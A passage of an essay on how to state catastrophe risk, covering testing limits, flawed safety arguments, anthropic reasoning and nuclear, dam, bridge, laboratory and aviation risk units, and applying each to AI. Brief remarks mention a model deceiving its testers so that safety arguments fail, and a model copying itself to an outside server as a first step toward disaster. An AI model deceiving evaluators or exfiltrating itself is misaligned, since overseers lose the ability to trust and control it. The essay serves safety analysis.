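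The 95% means that a rate at or above the limit would produce such a clean record at most 5% of the time, not that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit. The limit is also a poor substitute for an estimate. After 300 safe deployments it is 1%, and compounding 1% over the next 300 gives a 95% chance of catastrophe, an absurd conclusion to draw from a perfect record. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for this reason that "It is better to be candid than conservative" and recommends using all the available information. Adding up several such limits has a similar effect because, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out, the pessimism accumulates.

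Littlewood and Strigini asked what testing could prove about the very low failure rates that safety-critical software needs. They assumed a constant failure rate and an observer who starts out with no opinion about it. After a failure-free period t₀, the chance of getting through a further period t is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, testers would first have to observe a billion, which is more than 100,000 years. No practical test of this kind could show that a program meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

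An observer with strong prior beliefs can reach the target sooner, but only because the confidence comes from those beliefs rather than from the tests. Littlewood and Strigini show that testers who want a median time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, must practically believe in the million hours before they start.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't close the gap either. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the rest are increasingly hard to find. In one command and control system, total testing time was 22 times the program's estimated mean time to failure by the 40th failure, and 70 times by the 130th. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so testers need another long run without failures before they can trust it. The same concern applies when a developer retrains a model to remove a dangerous behaviour.

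A developer's history of safe products is weak evidence that the next one will be safe. If an observer starts with no opinion about a development method and sees it succeed n times out of n, the expected chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After twenty successes, that leaves a 4.5% chance of failure on the next product. The estimate also depends on the next product being similar to the last twenty, which Littlewood and Strigini consider an optimistic assumption even for ordinary software.

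Software may be ultra-reliable, but nobody could know that before a very long period of use. A developer who claims a catastrophe risk of one in a million per deployment may be right, but the claim must rest mainly on an argument about how the model works and what its safeguards prevent, and that argument could be wrong.

### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is really a conditional probability, the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the soundness of the argument, the full probability is:

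P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument has a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's own estimate and so makes up almost all of the total risk.

One in a thousand is, if anything, too low a chance of error to assume for the report. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis which estimated that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of theory, modelling and calculation. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving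 lithium-7. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used Imperial units where another expected metric.

Doubt about a tiny estimate, such as one in a billion, nearly always pushes it up, because the true risk can be only slightly lower but could be much higher. A mistake in a large estimate, such as the AI Futures Project's 75% chance of takeover under full-speed development, could easily mean that the true risk is lower.

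If the report's one in a billion is an annual figure, it grows to one in twenty million over fifty years of operation. The added risk from a possible flaw in the safety argument needn't grow, because an argument that covers all fifty years is either sound or flawed for the whole period. If the flaw leaves out a disaster that would strike in the first few days, the added risk is one in a million whether the machine runs for one year or fifty. If the flaw leaves out a small annual risk, the added risk does grow over time, but it can never exceed the one-in-a-thousand chance that the flaw exists.

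The two-class example has this structure. Suppose a developer argues that its models carry a risk of one in a million per deployment. Outsiders put the chance that this argument is wrong at 1%, and the risk per deployment if it is wrong at 10%. The risk from the first deployment is then about 0.1%, a thousand times the developer's figure. Further analysis that lowered the developer's estimate to one in a billion would barely change this result. A second, independent argument with its own 1% chance of error would cut the risk to about 0.001%, because both arguments would have to fail. But two arguments that rely on the same tests are not independent, and a model that deceives its testers would invalidate both.

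Ord and colleagues' main case is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, and they conclude that its safety report should not be the final word. Their example of a flawed safety argument comes from an earlier accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider on Long Island. Some people feared it could create "strangelets", hypothetical particles that might convert the Earth into a different form of matter. One influential analysis used the survival of stars under bombardment by cosmic rays to put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. The argument had about 30 steps, and an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) described what they saw as a gap in the reasoning, but by then the accelerator had already run for five years.

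### What our own survival shows

Tegmark and Bostrom objected that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. The Earth has lasted more than four billion years, but they argued that its survival couldn't rule out a universe in which catastrophes sterilise a typical region every 10,000 years and the Earth has merely been lucky. They used the date of the Earth's formation instead, reasoning that if catastrophes were frequent, most civilisations would have arisen earlier than ours. They concluded that natural catastrophes of this kind strike less often than about once in a billion years, and that the annual risk from accelerators is below one in a trillion.

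Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the formation date does not show this. If catastrophes strike at a constant rate, a planet's chance of lasting long enough to produce observers is the same whenever it formed. The calculation would work only if catastrophes could ruin a region long before it had any planets, which is implausible for most of the proposed dangers, such as asteroids. Ord and colleagues had presented Tegmark and Bostrom's work as correcting a flawed safety argument, but warned that the correction might also be flawed.

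The original objection is also disputed. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) claim in *Anthropic Shadow* that the historical record systematically understates the frequency of catastrophes that could have killed all observers. In their example, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and life has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Survivors would find eruptions in only about one period in eleven, so their records would understate the eruption rate by a factor of 5.5.

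*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. Life would last twenty periods in such a deadly world only about six times in a million, compared with about 18% of the time if eruptions really happened in one period in eleven. Long survival is therefore strong evidence against the deadly world, and survivors who find a long record with eruptions in one period in eleven should take that as roughly the true rate. Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the same record from a safe distance. Unlike an observer on Earth, the Martian could have found Earth dead, but both have the same evidence about volcanoes and should draw the same conclusion.

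Thomas's argument is stronger, because what an observer could have found doesn't change what the record contains. The dispute affects the two-class example only if the catastrophe would leave nobody alive to count deployments. In that case, Thomas's view allows survivors to lower their estimate of the next deployment's risk from 0.1% to 0.012% after twenty safe deployments, while the estimate stays at 0.1% if survival carries no information. Both sides would accept the lower figure for a catastrophe that kills millions and leaves billions alive.

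A more serious limitation of survival as evidence about AI is that nearly all of it comes from a world without AI. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use humanity's long history to estimate the maximum extinction risk from natural causes, and deliberately exclude dangers that people create. By Thomas's account of their calculation, 200,000 years of survival are a million times more likely if the annual extinction risk is one in 100 million than if it is about one in 14,000.

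The relevant record covers the roughly four years since chatbots built on such models came into wide use. For four years without a catastrophe, the rule of three, applied to time instead of trials, gives an upper limit on the hazard of 3/4 per year, which corresponds to a 53% chance of catastrophe each year. Even that weak limit assumes that the hazard stayed constant while the models became far more capable.

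## Risk per year: nuclear plants, dams, bridges and pathogen laboratories

Nuclear engineers had to estimate how often reactors would melt down before any large commercial reactor had done so. Their method, probabilistic risk assessment, splits an accident into steps that are common enough to measure, then multiplies the estimates for each step. The result is a frequency per reactor-year, which is one reactor operating for one year. Bridge and dam engineers also use annual figures. So did both sides in a dispute over dangerous influenza research, and their estimates differed by a factor of millions.

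### How engineers build an annual figure

An assessment starts from a list of initiating events, such as a burst pipe, a power cut or an earthquake, each with an estimated frequency per year. For each one, analysts draw an event tree, which branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. A fault tree then traces each system's failure back to particular pumps, valves and human errors, many of which have known failure rates from other industries. The frequency of core damage, meaning serious overheating of the reactor's fuel, is the sum over all the initiating events:

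frequency of core damage = Σ (frequency of event × probability that the barriers then fail)

If the main pumps that supply water to a reactor's boilers fail once in 100 years, and the automatic shutdown system fails once in 100,000 demands, the reactor will lose its water supply and keep running about once in 10 million years. The "per year" in this result comes entirely from the pump failure rate, because the shutdown figure is a probability per demand. Similarly, an AI developer who knows the probability that an attack defeats a safeguard can't state an annual risk without estimating the number of attacks per year.

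A reactor that shuts down correctly still needs cooling. If a single emergency pump fails once in 1,000 demands, the core overheats about once in 100,000 years, a hundred times more often than in the first sequence. Adding a second, independent pump would reduce that to once in 100 million years. But if both pumps share an electricity supply that fails once in 10,000 demands, the core overheats about once in a million years, nearly always because the supply has failed. Designers therefore often run one pump on electricity and another on steam.

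Human error is harder to include. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators misread their instruments and switched off the emergency cooling. At Chernobyl in 1986, staff disabled one safety device after another to run an experiment. In both cases, people who misunderstood the state of the plant disabled several safeguards at once. Analysts have far less data on such misunderstandings than on slips and lapses. British regulators once used judgement to allow for what they could not calculate. Their calculations gave about one uncontrolled release in a million years, and they allowed for a rate up to ten times higher.

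### The US safety goals and their substitutes

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued a first policy statement on safety goals in 1983 and a final one in 1986. Under the final version, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident for people living near a plant should not exceed 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents, and their risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of their cancer risk from all other causes.

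In the 1980s, accidents killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year and cancer killed about 2 in 1,000. The goals therefore came to 5 in 10 million a year for prompt death and 2 in a million a year for cancer death. Analysts still use these numbers, although the background risks have changed. If they recalculated the goals whenever those risks changed, the limit on reactors would tighten when cars became safer and loosen when fatal overdoses rose.

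Checking a plant against a goal for individual deaths is hard because the result depends on the weather, where people live and how fast they evacuate, so regulators mostly use measures of what happens to the reactor itself. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, which compares several industries, gives the US limits as one in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage and one in a million for a large radioactive release. It gives the French limit for core damage as one in 100,000. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed the one-in-a-million figure in 1986, but its staff later found it stricter than the health goals required and now generally use one in 100,000 for a "large early release", which happens before people nearby can get away.

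A large early release once in 100,000 years meets the health goal of 5 in 10 million if it gives a typical neighbour no more than a 5% chance of prompt death. Core damage once in 10,000 years meets the cancer goal if it gives that neighbour no more than a 2% chance of fatal cancer. The accuracy of the substitutes depends on these percentages, which vary with the plant and its surroundings.

Core damage is a poor measure of harm. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl each count as one damaged core, but the first released little radiation and the second contaminated much of Europe. However, engineers can estimate the frequency of core damage without modelling what happens outside the plant. A measure of AI risk based on an early stage, such as a model copying itself to an outside server, could likewise be estimated without modelling what follows, but it would need a second figure for how often that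 stage leads to disaster.

According to NRC staff, the 1986 statement was never a regulation, though it shaped later ones, and its goals do not cover the environment, workers or activities other than running reactors. Leaving out the environment matters because a goal stated only in deaths can miss most of the damage from an accident. The Fukushima meltdowns of 2011 drove more than 100,000 people from their homes but caused few if any deaths from radiation.

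### From one reactor to a fleet

The owner of one reactor and the government of a country with a hundred reactors can interpret the same target very differently. The table assumes that every reactor runs exactly at the stated limit and that accidents are independent.

| Fleet over 40 years | Reactor-years | At 1 in 10,000 | At 1 in 100,000 | At 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 reactor | 40 | 0.4% | 0.04% | 0.004% |
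| 100 reactors | 4,000 | 33% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 400 reactors | 16,000 | 80% | 15% | 1.6% |

A country with 100 reactors that just met the US limit for core damage would have a one-in-three chance of at least one such accident in 40 years. Many plants have calculated risks well below the limit, but those calculations share methods and assumptions, so an error in one may recur in many others.

Commercial reactors around the world have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At a rate of one in 10,000 per reactor-year, that would produce two cases of core damage on average. Leaving aside experimental reactors and some smaller accidents in which fuel melted, five power reactors have suffered meltdowns: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima Daiichi. If the true rate were one in 10,000, five or more independent meltdowns would occur only about 5% of the time. But a single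 tsunami caused all three at Fukushima. If they count as one accident, the total is three, and three or more accidents would occur 32% of the time at the same rate. The record is therefore much weaker evidence against that rate when the analyst counts accidents instead of reactors.

The worldwide record looks much worse against a limit of one large release per million reactor-years. At that rate, the expected number over 20,000 reactor-years would be 0.02, but there have been two accidents with large releases, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The chance of two or more would be about one in 5,000, so the world's reactors as a group were almost certainly not that safe. This doesn't prove that American reactors missed American targets, since neither plant was under US regulation. US reactors have had one meltdown and no large release in more than 4,000 reactor-years. That record is compatible with the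 core-damage limit but far too short to test the large-release limit.

In 1988, British regulators judged that one considerable accident per 10,000 years, across all the reactors in a national programme, would be just tolerable. With 20 reactors, this would mean a limit of one in 200,000 a year for each. The regulators later switched to a limit for each plant, because nobody knew how risky future designs would be and competing utilities would propose new plants one at a time. A limit for each plant is easier to apply, but the total risk grows with every approval, even if every plant complies.

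### Shared sites and shutdowns

The Fukushima accident also exposed a weakness in assessing reactors one at a time. Suppose a site has six reactors, each with a core-damage frequency of one in 10,000 a year. The reactors might fail independently, or half of each reactor's risk might come from a flood that would destroy all six.

| | Independent failures | Half the risk from a shared flood |
|---|---|---|
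| Each reactor | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| At least one meltdown on the site | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 2,900 |
| Two or more in the same year | 1 in 6.7 million | 1 in 20,000 |

The figure per reactor-year is the same in both versions. With the shared flood, accidents are rarer, but multiple meltdowns are more than 300 times as likely, and emergency crews would have to deal with six damaged reactors at once. An assessment of one reactor would usually assume that its neighbours were intact and could lend equipment and staff.

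Risk per reactor-year can also average over large differences within the year. Operators shut reactors down for refuelling, typically for a few weeks every year or two. The fuel still needs cooling then, but some safety systems may be out of service and the containment may be open. For example, a reactor with a hazard of 0.5 in 10,000 a year while running, and ten times that rate during a one-month shutdown, would have a total risk of about 0.9 in 10,000 over the year. Almost half of that risk would come from the shutdown, and an assessment that covered only full-power operation would leave it out.

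The consultation draft of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, warns against relying on an annual average to justify short periods of higher risk. It tells inspectors to be wary of operators who justify a dangerous period by its short duration and then keep extending it. It also says operators should not change how often they carry out an activity merely to reduce the annualised risk. An AI company could produce a similarly misleading average by spreading the risk of a two-week trial with weak safeguards over a whole year.

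Some assessments also leave out parts of the plant. EDF Energy noted that its analysis of a reactor design proposed for Britain did not yet cover radioactive sources other than the reactor's primary system and the spent fuel pool. A low figure per reactor-year may therefore exclude some of the sources on the site that could release radiation.

### What the UK limits refer to

Writers on AI often use nuclear limits as a standard for comparison. In Britain, the individual risk of death to a person off a nuclear site from accidents at the site is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million per year. ONR's *Radiological Analysis for Fault Conditions* (2024) gives the figures in this unit. Koessler and colleagues report the same numbers "per plant-year", which is misleading because the figures measure the risk to an individual.

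Under the actual limit, a plant where 10,000 neighbours each ran a one-in-10,000 annual risk would cause an average of one death a year and still be at the boundary of what ONR tolerates. A limit of one death per 10,000 plant-years would be 10,000 times stricter for that plant. In practice most neighbours face a much lower risk, because the risk is calculated for someone especially exposed and operators must reduce risks further wherever reasonably practicable.

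The individual figure covers accidents at the whole site, so "per plant" is also the wrong scope for it. Three reactors on one site must together stay within one in 10,000. If each had its own limit of one in 10,000, a neighbour could face a risk of three in 10,000.

British regulators based the limits on comparisons with ordinary life. They found that one in 1,000 a year was about the highest risk of death that any large group of workers ordinarily accepted. They set the maximum for the public at one in 10,000, which was roughly the risk of dying in a traffic accident, and adopted a stricter benchmark of one in 100,000 for new nuclear stations. The risk of being electrocuted at home, which most people don't worry about, was roughly one in a million.

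A better comparison for AI catastrophe is ONR's separate target for accidents that kill 100 people or more. Its upper figure is one in 100,000 a year for each site and its lower figure is one in 10 million, both ten times stricter than the corresponding figures for an individual. Treating one in 10,000, the upper figure for an individual, as the British limit on a nuclear disaster therefore makes British regulation look ten times laxer than it is. ONR says these targets are not legal limits. The 2026 draft keeps the numbers but renames the lower figure the "regulatory focus level", because inspectors should not spend effort seeking improvements below it.

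### Bridges: a lifetime or a year

The national bridge design code in the United States sets its reliability target over a bridge's assumed 75-year life. The target is a reliability index of 3.5, which means that the average margin between a component's strength and its load is 3.5 standard deviations above zero. If the margin follows a normal distribution, the probability that the load exceeds the component's strength during those 75 years is about 2.3 in 10,000.

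Spread evenly over 75 years, that risk comes to about 3 in a million per year. A reader who misses the unit could think the annual figure describes a bridge 75 times safer, though it is the same bridge. Only the annual figure can be compared with a reactor's one in 10,000 per year, but someone deciding whether to build the bridge may care more about the lifetime risk.

The actual annual risk probably rises as a bridge ages, because steel corrodes, concrete cracks and lorries get heavier. An old bridge could therefore be well above 3 in a million a year and still meet the lifetime target. The lifetime figure also stops being valid if the owner keeps the bridge open for 100 years, as owners often do.

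The United States has more than 600,000 road bridges. If each had an annual risk of failure of 3 in a million, about two would fail in an average year. Many more actually collapse, largely because floods wash away foundations and vehicles or ships hit supports. The 3.5 target was meant to cover only whether structural members can carry their ordinary loads. A calculated probability may therefore be accurate for the failures in the model but a poor guide to how often bridges collapse.

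### Dams: frequency against deaths

A single annual probability summarizes a dam's risk poorly because the number of deaths depends on how the dam fails. A slow leak may give a town time to evacuate, but a sudden collapse at night may not. Dam engineers therefore use a frequency-fatality curve, or F–N curve, which shows the annual frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. Both axes are usually logarithmic so that one chart can cover accidents with anywhere from one death to thousands.

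As an invented example, take a dam that can fail in three ways:

| Type of failure | Deaths | Frequency per year | Frequency of at least this many deaths | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow leak | 5 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 9,000 | 0.0005 |
| Flood over the top | 200 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 91,000 | 0.002 |
| Sudden collapse at night | 3,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 0.003 |

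The fourth column gives the points on the curve. If an owner reported only that the dam fails about once in 9,000 years, that figure would mostly reflect slow leaks. The night-time collapse accounts for less than 1% of failures but more than half of the expected deaths.

A regulator can draw a limit on the same chart. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which owns many large dams in the American West, uses a guideline equivalent to an average of 0.001 deaths a year. On the chart this is a line with a slope of −1, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. The line passes through one in 10,000 a year for 10 deaths and one in 100,000 a year for 100 deaths, which is also ONR's upper figure for a nuclear site. The example dam is below the line for the leak but above it for the two deadlier failures, so its owner should look at those first.

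Some regulators require a steeper line. The Dutch guideline for hazardous industrial sites has a slope of −2, so an accident ten times as deadly must be a hundred times rarer. The reasoning is that 1,000 deaths in one disaster are worse for a society than 1,000 deaths in separate accidents. Critics reply that every victim matters equally and that money spent on preventing highly publicized disasters could save more lives elsewhere. The case for a steeper line is stronger for very large catastrophes, because a society that loses most of its people may never recover.

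Extending the American line to eight billion deaths would give a limit of about one in eight trillion a year. Dam engineers never intended the line to be used that way, and no analysis could establish a probability that small. But anyone who wants to apply existing safety standards to AI has to explain why the limit for the worst outcomes should be higher than the extended line gives.

### The dispute over pathogen laboratories

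In 2012 two research groups reported that they had adapted avian influenza to spread between mammals. Supporters thought such experiments would help the world prepare for pandemics, while critics feared that an infected worker could start one. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby estimated the danger from one high-containment laboratory operating for one year, a unit that could apply to any such laboratory.

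One estimate of the pandemic risk from pathogen laboratories multiplies the rate of staff infections by the chance that an infection would spread widely. US reports showed four infections of laboratory staff in fewer than 2,044 laboratory-years, or at least 0.2% per laboratory-year. For a highly transmissible influenza virus, the estimate uses a 5% to 60% chance of wide spread. This gives a pandemic risk of about 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year.

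For a programme of ten laboratories over ten years, that comes to a risk of between 1% and 10%. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, preferred to discuss the risk for a whole research programme, and argued that even one of moderate size would put many lives at risk. The programme is the more useful unit for an agency that funds the field, just as the fleet is for a government that licenses reactors.

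Lipsitch and Inglesby also used a second set of records, which counted hours of work, and got 0.05% to 0.6% per full-time worker-year. The two ranges look more similar than they are because their units differ. In a laboratory with five full-time workers, the second estimate is about 0.25% to 3% per laboratory-year, at least 25 times the first.

Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the two influenza groups, replied in Fouchier (2015), *Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets*. He estimated that his own laboratory would cause an infection that spread to others less than once in 33 billion years. That rate is at least three million times lower than the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's first range.

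The choice of unit explains almost none of this gap, since both figures refer to a year of work in one laboratory. In a laboratory with ten workers, confusing a laboratory-year with a worker-year would change the result by a factor of ten, far less than the factor of three million between the two figures.

The data account for some of it. The early estimates relied on reports to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from 2004 to 2010, which Fouchier accepted as the most recent available, despite their limitations. None of the reported infections involved a virus, so a laboratory that works only with influenza could argue that the relevant number was zero.

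*Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2015) uses the rule of three, which gives only an upper limit on the rate. Even if all 2,044 laboratory-years had involved viruses, the upper limit would be 0.15%, slightly below the original 0.2%. If only half had, it would be 0.29%. Lipsitch and Inglesby add that workers in China, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Russia and Taiwan had caught infections in or from high-containment laboratories, and that most countries underreport such cases. The US record is therefore consistent with a rate much lower than 0.2%, but provides no positive evidence for one.

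That leaves the assumptions, mainly those about safeguards. Fouchier pointed out that his staff worked in pairs, handled the virus inside sealed cabinets, wore masks and were vaccinated against the strain. He had a good case that an average for all US laboratories overstated the risk in his. But a millionfold reduction would require six safeguards that each cut the risk tenfold and fail independently. Some accidents bypass several safeguards at once. In 2014, US government scientists discovered that one of their laboratories had contaminated a harmless influenza sample with a deadly avian strain and shipped it to colleagues, who had no reason to take precautions against that strain.

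One chance in 33 billion is also far smaller than the chance of a mistake in the argument for it. If there were even a one-in-1,000 chance that Fouchier's analysis was wrong and the true risk was his critics' lowest figure, the overall risk would be about one in 10 million a year, more than 3,000 times his estimate. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure may well be too high for a carefully run laboratory, but it's a better starting point for a funding agency, which has to allow for laboratories less careful than Fouchier's.

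According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the US government paused new funding for such experiments in October 2014 and lifted the pause in December 2017. The oversight framework that replaced it covers pathogens that are "likely highly transmissible" and "likely highly virulent", but sets no limit per laboratory-year. Years later, the editorial *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern* noted that scientists had never resolved the controversy.

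## Risk per hour, per flight and per demand

A reactor runs for most of the year, so a year is a natural unit for its risk. An airplane may fly 3,000 hours in a year or none, an emergency shutdown system may have to act once in a decade, and a rocket takes about ten minutes to reach orbit. Regulators therefore measure the risk of these machines by use instead of by calendar time. Use can be counted in hours, flights, launches or emergencies, and the choice can change which of two machines looks safer.

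### Where one in a billion comes from

Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour began with Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators estimated that airliners had about one serious accident per million flight-hours. They attributed roughly 10% of those accidents to the airplane's systems, such as its flight controls and electrical power. They reasoned that a new design should do no worse, so all the system failures that could destroy the airplane should together occur no more than once in 10 million flight-hours.

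This total was hard to enforce, because nobody could tell whether a design met it until engineers had analysed every system numerically and added up the results. Europe's earlier counterpart to the FAA guidance explains how regulators got round the problem. They assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an airplane has about 100 failure conditions that would prevent it from flying on and landing safely. A failure condition is a dangerous state of the airplane, such as the loss of all hydraulic power, which several different combinations of faults might bring about. Dividing the total equally among the 100 gives the limit for each:

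(1 in 1,000,000 × 10%) ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight-hour

Engineers could then check one failure condition at a time, but the total holds only if the guess of 100 is about right. The FAA also accepts results up to three times the limit as "on the order of" one in a billion. An airplane with 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each at three in a billion, would have a total risk of 9 in 10 million per hour, almost the whole accident rate the British regulators started from.

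The FAA adopted the limit in 1982 and kept it in its 2024 guidance, where it explains that the limit is not a goal for the accident rate. The agency kept it because airplanes designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. Deriving the limit again today would make it stricter, because airlines now have roughly one fatal accident per 10 million flight-hours from all causes, about the rate the original derivation allowed for systems alone.

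Aviation's one-in-a-billion figure also doesn't cover every kind of failure. The rules don't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however rare it is, so a part that breaks once in 100 billion hours can still be unacceptable. The FAA does not think anyone can usefully put a probability on crew errors. The older European guidance takes the same view of software mistakes, and American and European regulators instead set standards for how developers write and check software. An AI model is more like software than like a hydraulic pump, so applying "one in a billion, as in aviation" to AI means using a number that aviation doesn't apply to software and that no practical amount of testing could confirm.

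### From one failure condition to a fleet

The table shows what the limit would permit if an airplane had 100 failure conditions, each with a probability of exactly one in a billion per hour.

| Exposure | Flight-hours | Expected catastrophes from one failure condition | Expected catastrophes from all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One airplane's working life | 60,000 | 0.00006 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 airplanes of one type | 60 million | 0.06 | 6 |
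| A best-selling type | 500 million | 0.5 | 50 |

Real airplanes do far better than the last column, mainly because most of their systems are well inside the limit.

The FAA also defines its standard in words. A catastrophic failure condition must be so improbable that nobody expects it to occur during the entire operating life of all airplanes of the type. For a type that flies 60 million hours in total, a failure condition at the numerical limit has a 6% chance of ever occurring, which fits the verbal definition fairly well. For a type that flies 500 million hours, the chance is 39%, so the verbal definition is stricter than the numerical limit, which stays the same per hour however many airplanes the manufacturer sells.

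The fleet calculation also changes the comparison between aviation and the AI Futures Project's proposed limit of 1% per company per month. Suppose an airline flies 100,000 hours a month in airplanes whose 100 failure conditions are all at the limit:

100 × 1 in a billion × 100,000 = 1% per month

The two published numbers differ by a factor of ten million, but both are 1% when expressed per company per month. The risks still differ in severity, because the airline's 1% is a chance of losing one airplane and the AI company's 1% is a chance of an irreversible takeover.

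### Averaging over a flight

Engineers calculate the FAA's measure, called in full "average probability per flight hour", in four steps. First, they describe the average flight for the type of airplane, including its length and the time it spends in each phase, such as take-off, cruise and landing. Second, they calculate the probability that the failure condition occurs on one such flight. The flight's cumulative hazard H is the sum, over all phases, of the hazard rate times the length of the phase, and the probability is again 1 − exp(−H). Third, they average this probability over many flights. Finally, they divide by the length of the average flight in hours.

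The third step is necessary because some faults stay hidden until a mechanic looks for them. Suppose a backup pump fails once in a million hours with no warning to the crew, and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours. The chance that the pump has failed is 1 in 1,000 just before a check and averages 1 in 2,000 over the whole interval. If the main pump also fails once in a million hours, the average risk of losing both is 1 in 2 billion per hour, which is within the limit.

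But an airplane flying with a broken backup has a risk of 1 in a million per hour, a thousand times the limit, and nobody on board knows the backup is broken. The average stays within the limit only because such flights are rare. The FAA therefore sets two more limits for catastrophes caused by just two failures. The chance that the hidden fault is present should be no more than about 1 in 1,000, and the hourly risk while it is present should be no more than about 1 in 100,000.

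MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B*, a critique on an engineering website, gives the example of a hidden fault that arises seven times in the life of a fleet. If mechanics find it after 10 flights each time, 70 flights take place with an airplane one failure away from catastrophe. If they check only every 10,000 flights, 70,000 flights do. The danger is then a thousand times greater, although the fault arises just as often. According to MathPages, the FAA's 2024 formula for hidden faults is incoherent and seems intended to measure how often a fault arises, which would miss this difference. The FAA's written instructions are easier to defend, since they tell engineers to add up the probabilities for all the flights and divide by the number of flights.

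### When the danger comes at take-off and landing

The International Federation of Airworthiness, an aviation safety body, observes that people quote accident rates per flight, per departure or per flight-hour. It prefers hours because time of exposure "relates best to our lives." A per-hour rate works well for a danger present throughout the flight, but much of the danger in flying comes near the ground.

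As an invented example, suppose take-off and landing together carry a risk of 10 in 100 million per flight, and each hour in the air adds 1 in 100 million.

| Length of flight | Risk per flight (in 100 million) | Risk per hour (in 100 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 11 | 11 |
| 2 hours | 12 | 6 |
| 5 hours | 15 | 3 |
| 10 hours | 20 | 2 |

The ten-hour flight is nearly twice as dangerous as the one-hour flight, but its risk per hour is less than a fifth as high. A passenger deciding whether to make a trip needs the figure per flight. For a passenger who must travel a long way, one ten-hour flight is safer than five two-hour flights, because the total risk is 20 rather than 60.

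The same effect can decide whether a design meets the regulations. MathPages' *Normalized Average Probability* considers a system whose failure would be catastrophic only in the first 30 minutes of a flight, when the hazard is 2 in 100 million per hour. That makes the risk 1 in 100 million per flight. If the airplane makes ten-hour flights, dividing by the length of the flight gives one in a billion per hour, and the system just passes. If it makes two-hour flights, the same system has a risk of five in a billion per hour and fails. In 10 million hours of flying, the first type of airplane takes off a million times and the second five million times, so the second has five times as many accidents from this cause.

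When a danger belongs to one phase of flight, the FAA's guidance is instead to divide the risk per flight by one hour, however long the flight is. The system in the example then has a risk of ten in a billion on both airplanes and fails on both. In effect, the FAA limits the risk from these dangers to one in a billion per flight, so the uneventful hours after a risky take-off don't lower the calculated risk.

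MathPages objects to the FAA's rule because dividing by flight length was meant to hold different airplanes to the same number of deaths per passenger-mile. Hours are a fair substitute for miles because large jets cruise at similar speeds. On a ten-hour flight, the rule allows a risk of ten in a billion for a fault that could strike at any moment, but one in a billion for a fault that could strike only at take-off. A passenger has no reason to care which of the two causes the crash. MathPages also criticizes the rule for departing from European practice.

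If the goal is safety per mile travelled, MathPages is right, and the FAA's rule is stricter than necessary for long-haul airplanes. But people who live beside a runway gain nothing from a long cruise, so the relevant figure for them is the risk per flight.

The problem gets worse when regulators apply the hourly limit to a new kind of vehicle. The federation reports that European regulators planned to apply the limit of one in a billion per hour to electric air taxis that carry passengers over crowded areas. If an air taxi's flights last 15 minutes, and take-off and landing together add a risk of one in a billion per flight, the hourly risk is four in a billion. An airliner with the same risk per flight but ten-hour flights would have an hourly risk of one in 10 billion, a fortieth of the air taxi's.

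### Control systems: per demand or per hour

IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, uses one of two units, depending on how often a safety function has to act. If it has to act no more than once a year, the unit is the average probability of a dangerous failure on demand, where a demand is an occasion when the function has to act. A valve that cuts off the gas to a furnace when the pressure rises too high, for example, may have to act only once in several years. If the function acts more often, or continuously like the controller that regulates the furnace's flame, the unit is dangerous failures per hour.

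The standard has four levels of reliability, called safety integrity levels, and level 4 is the strictest.

| Level | Dangerous failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
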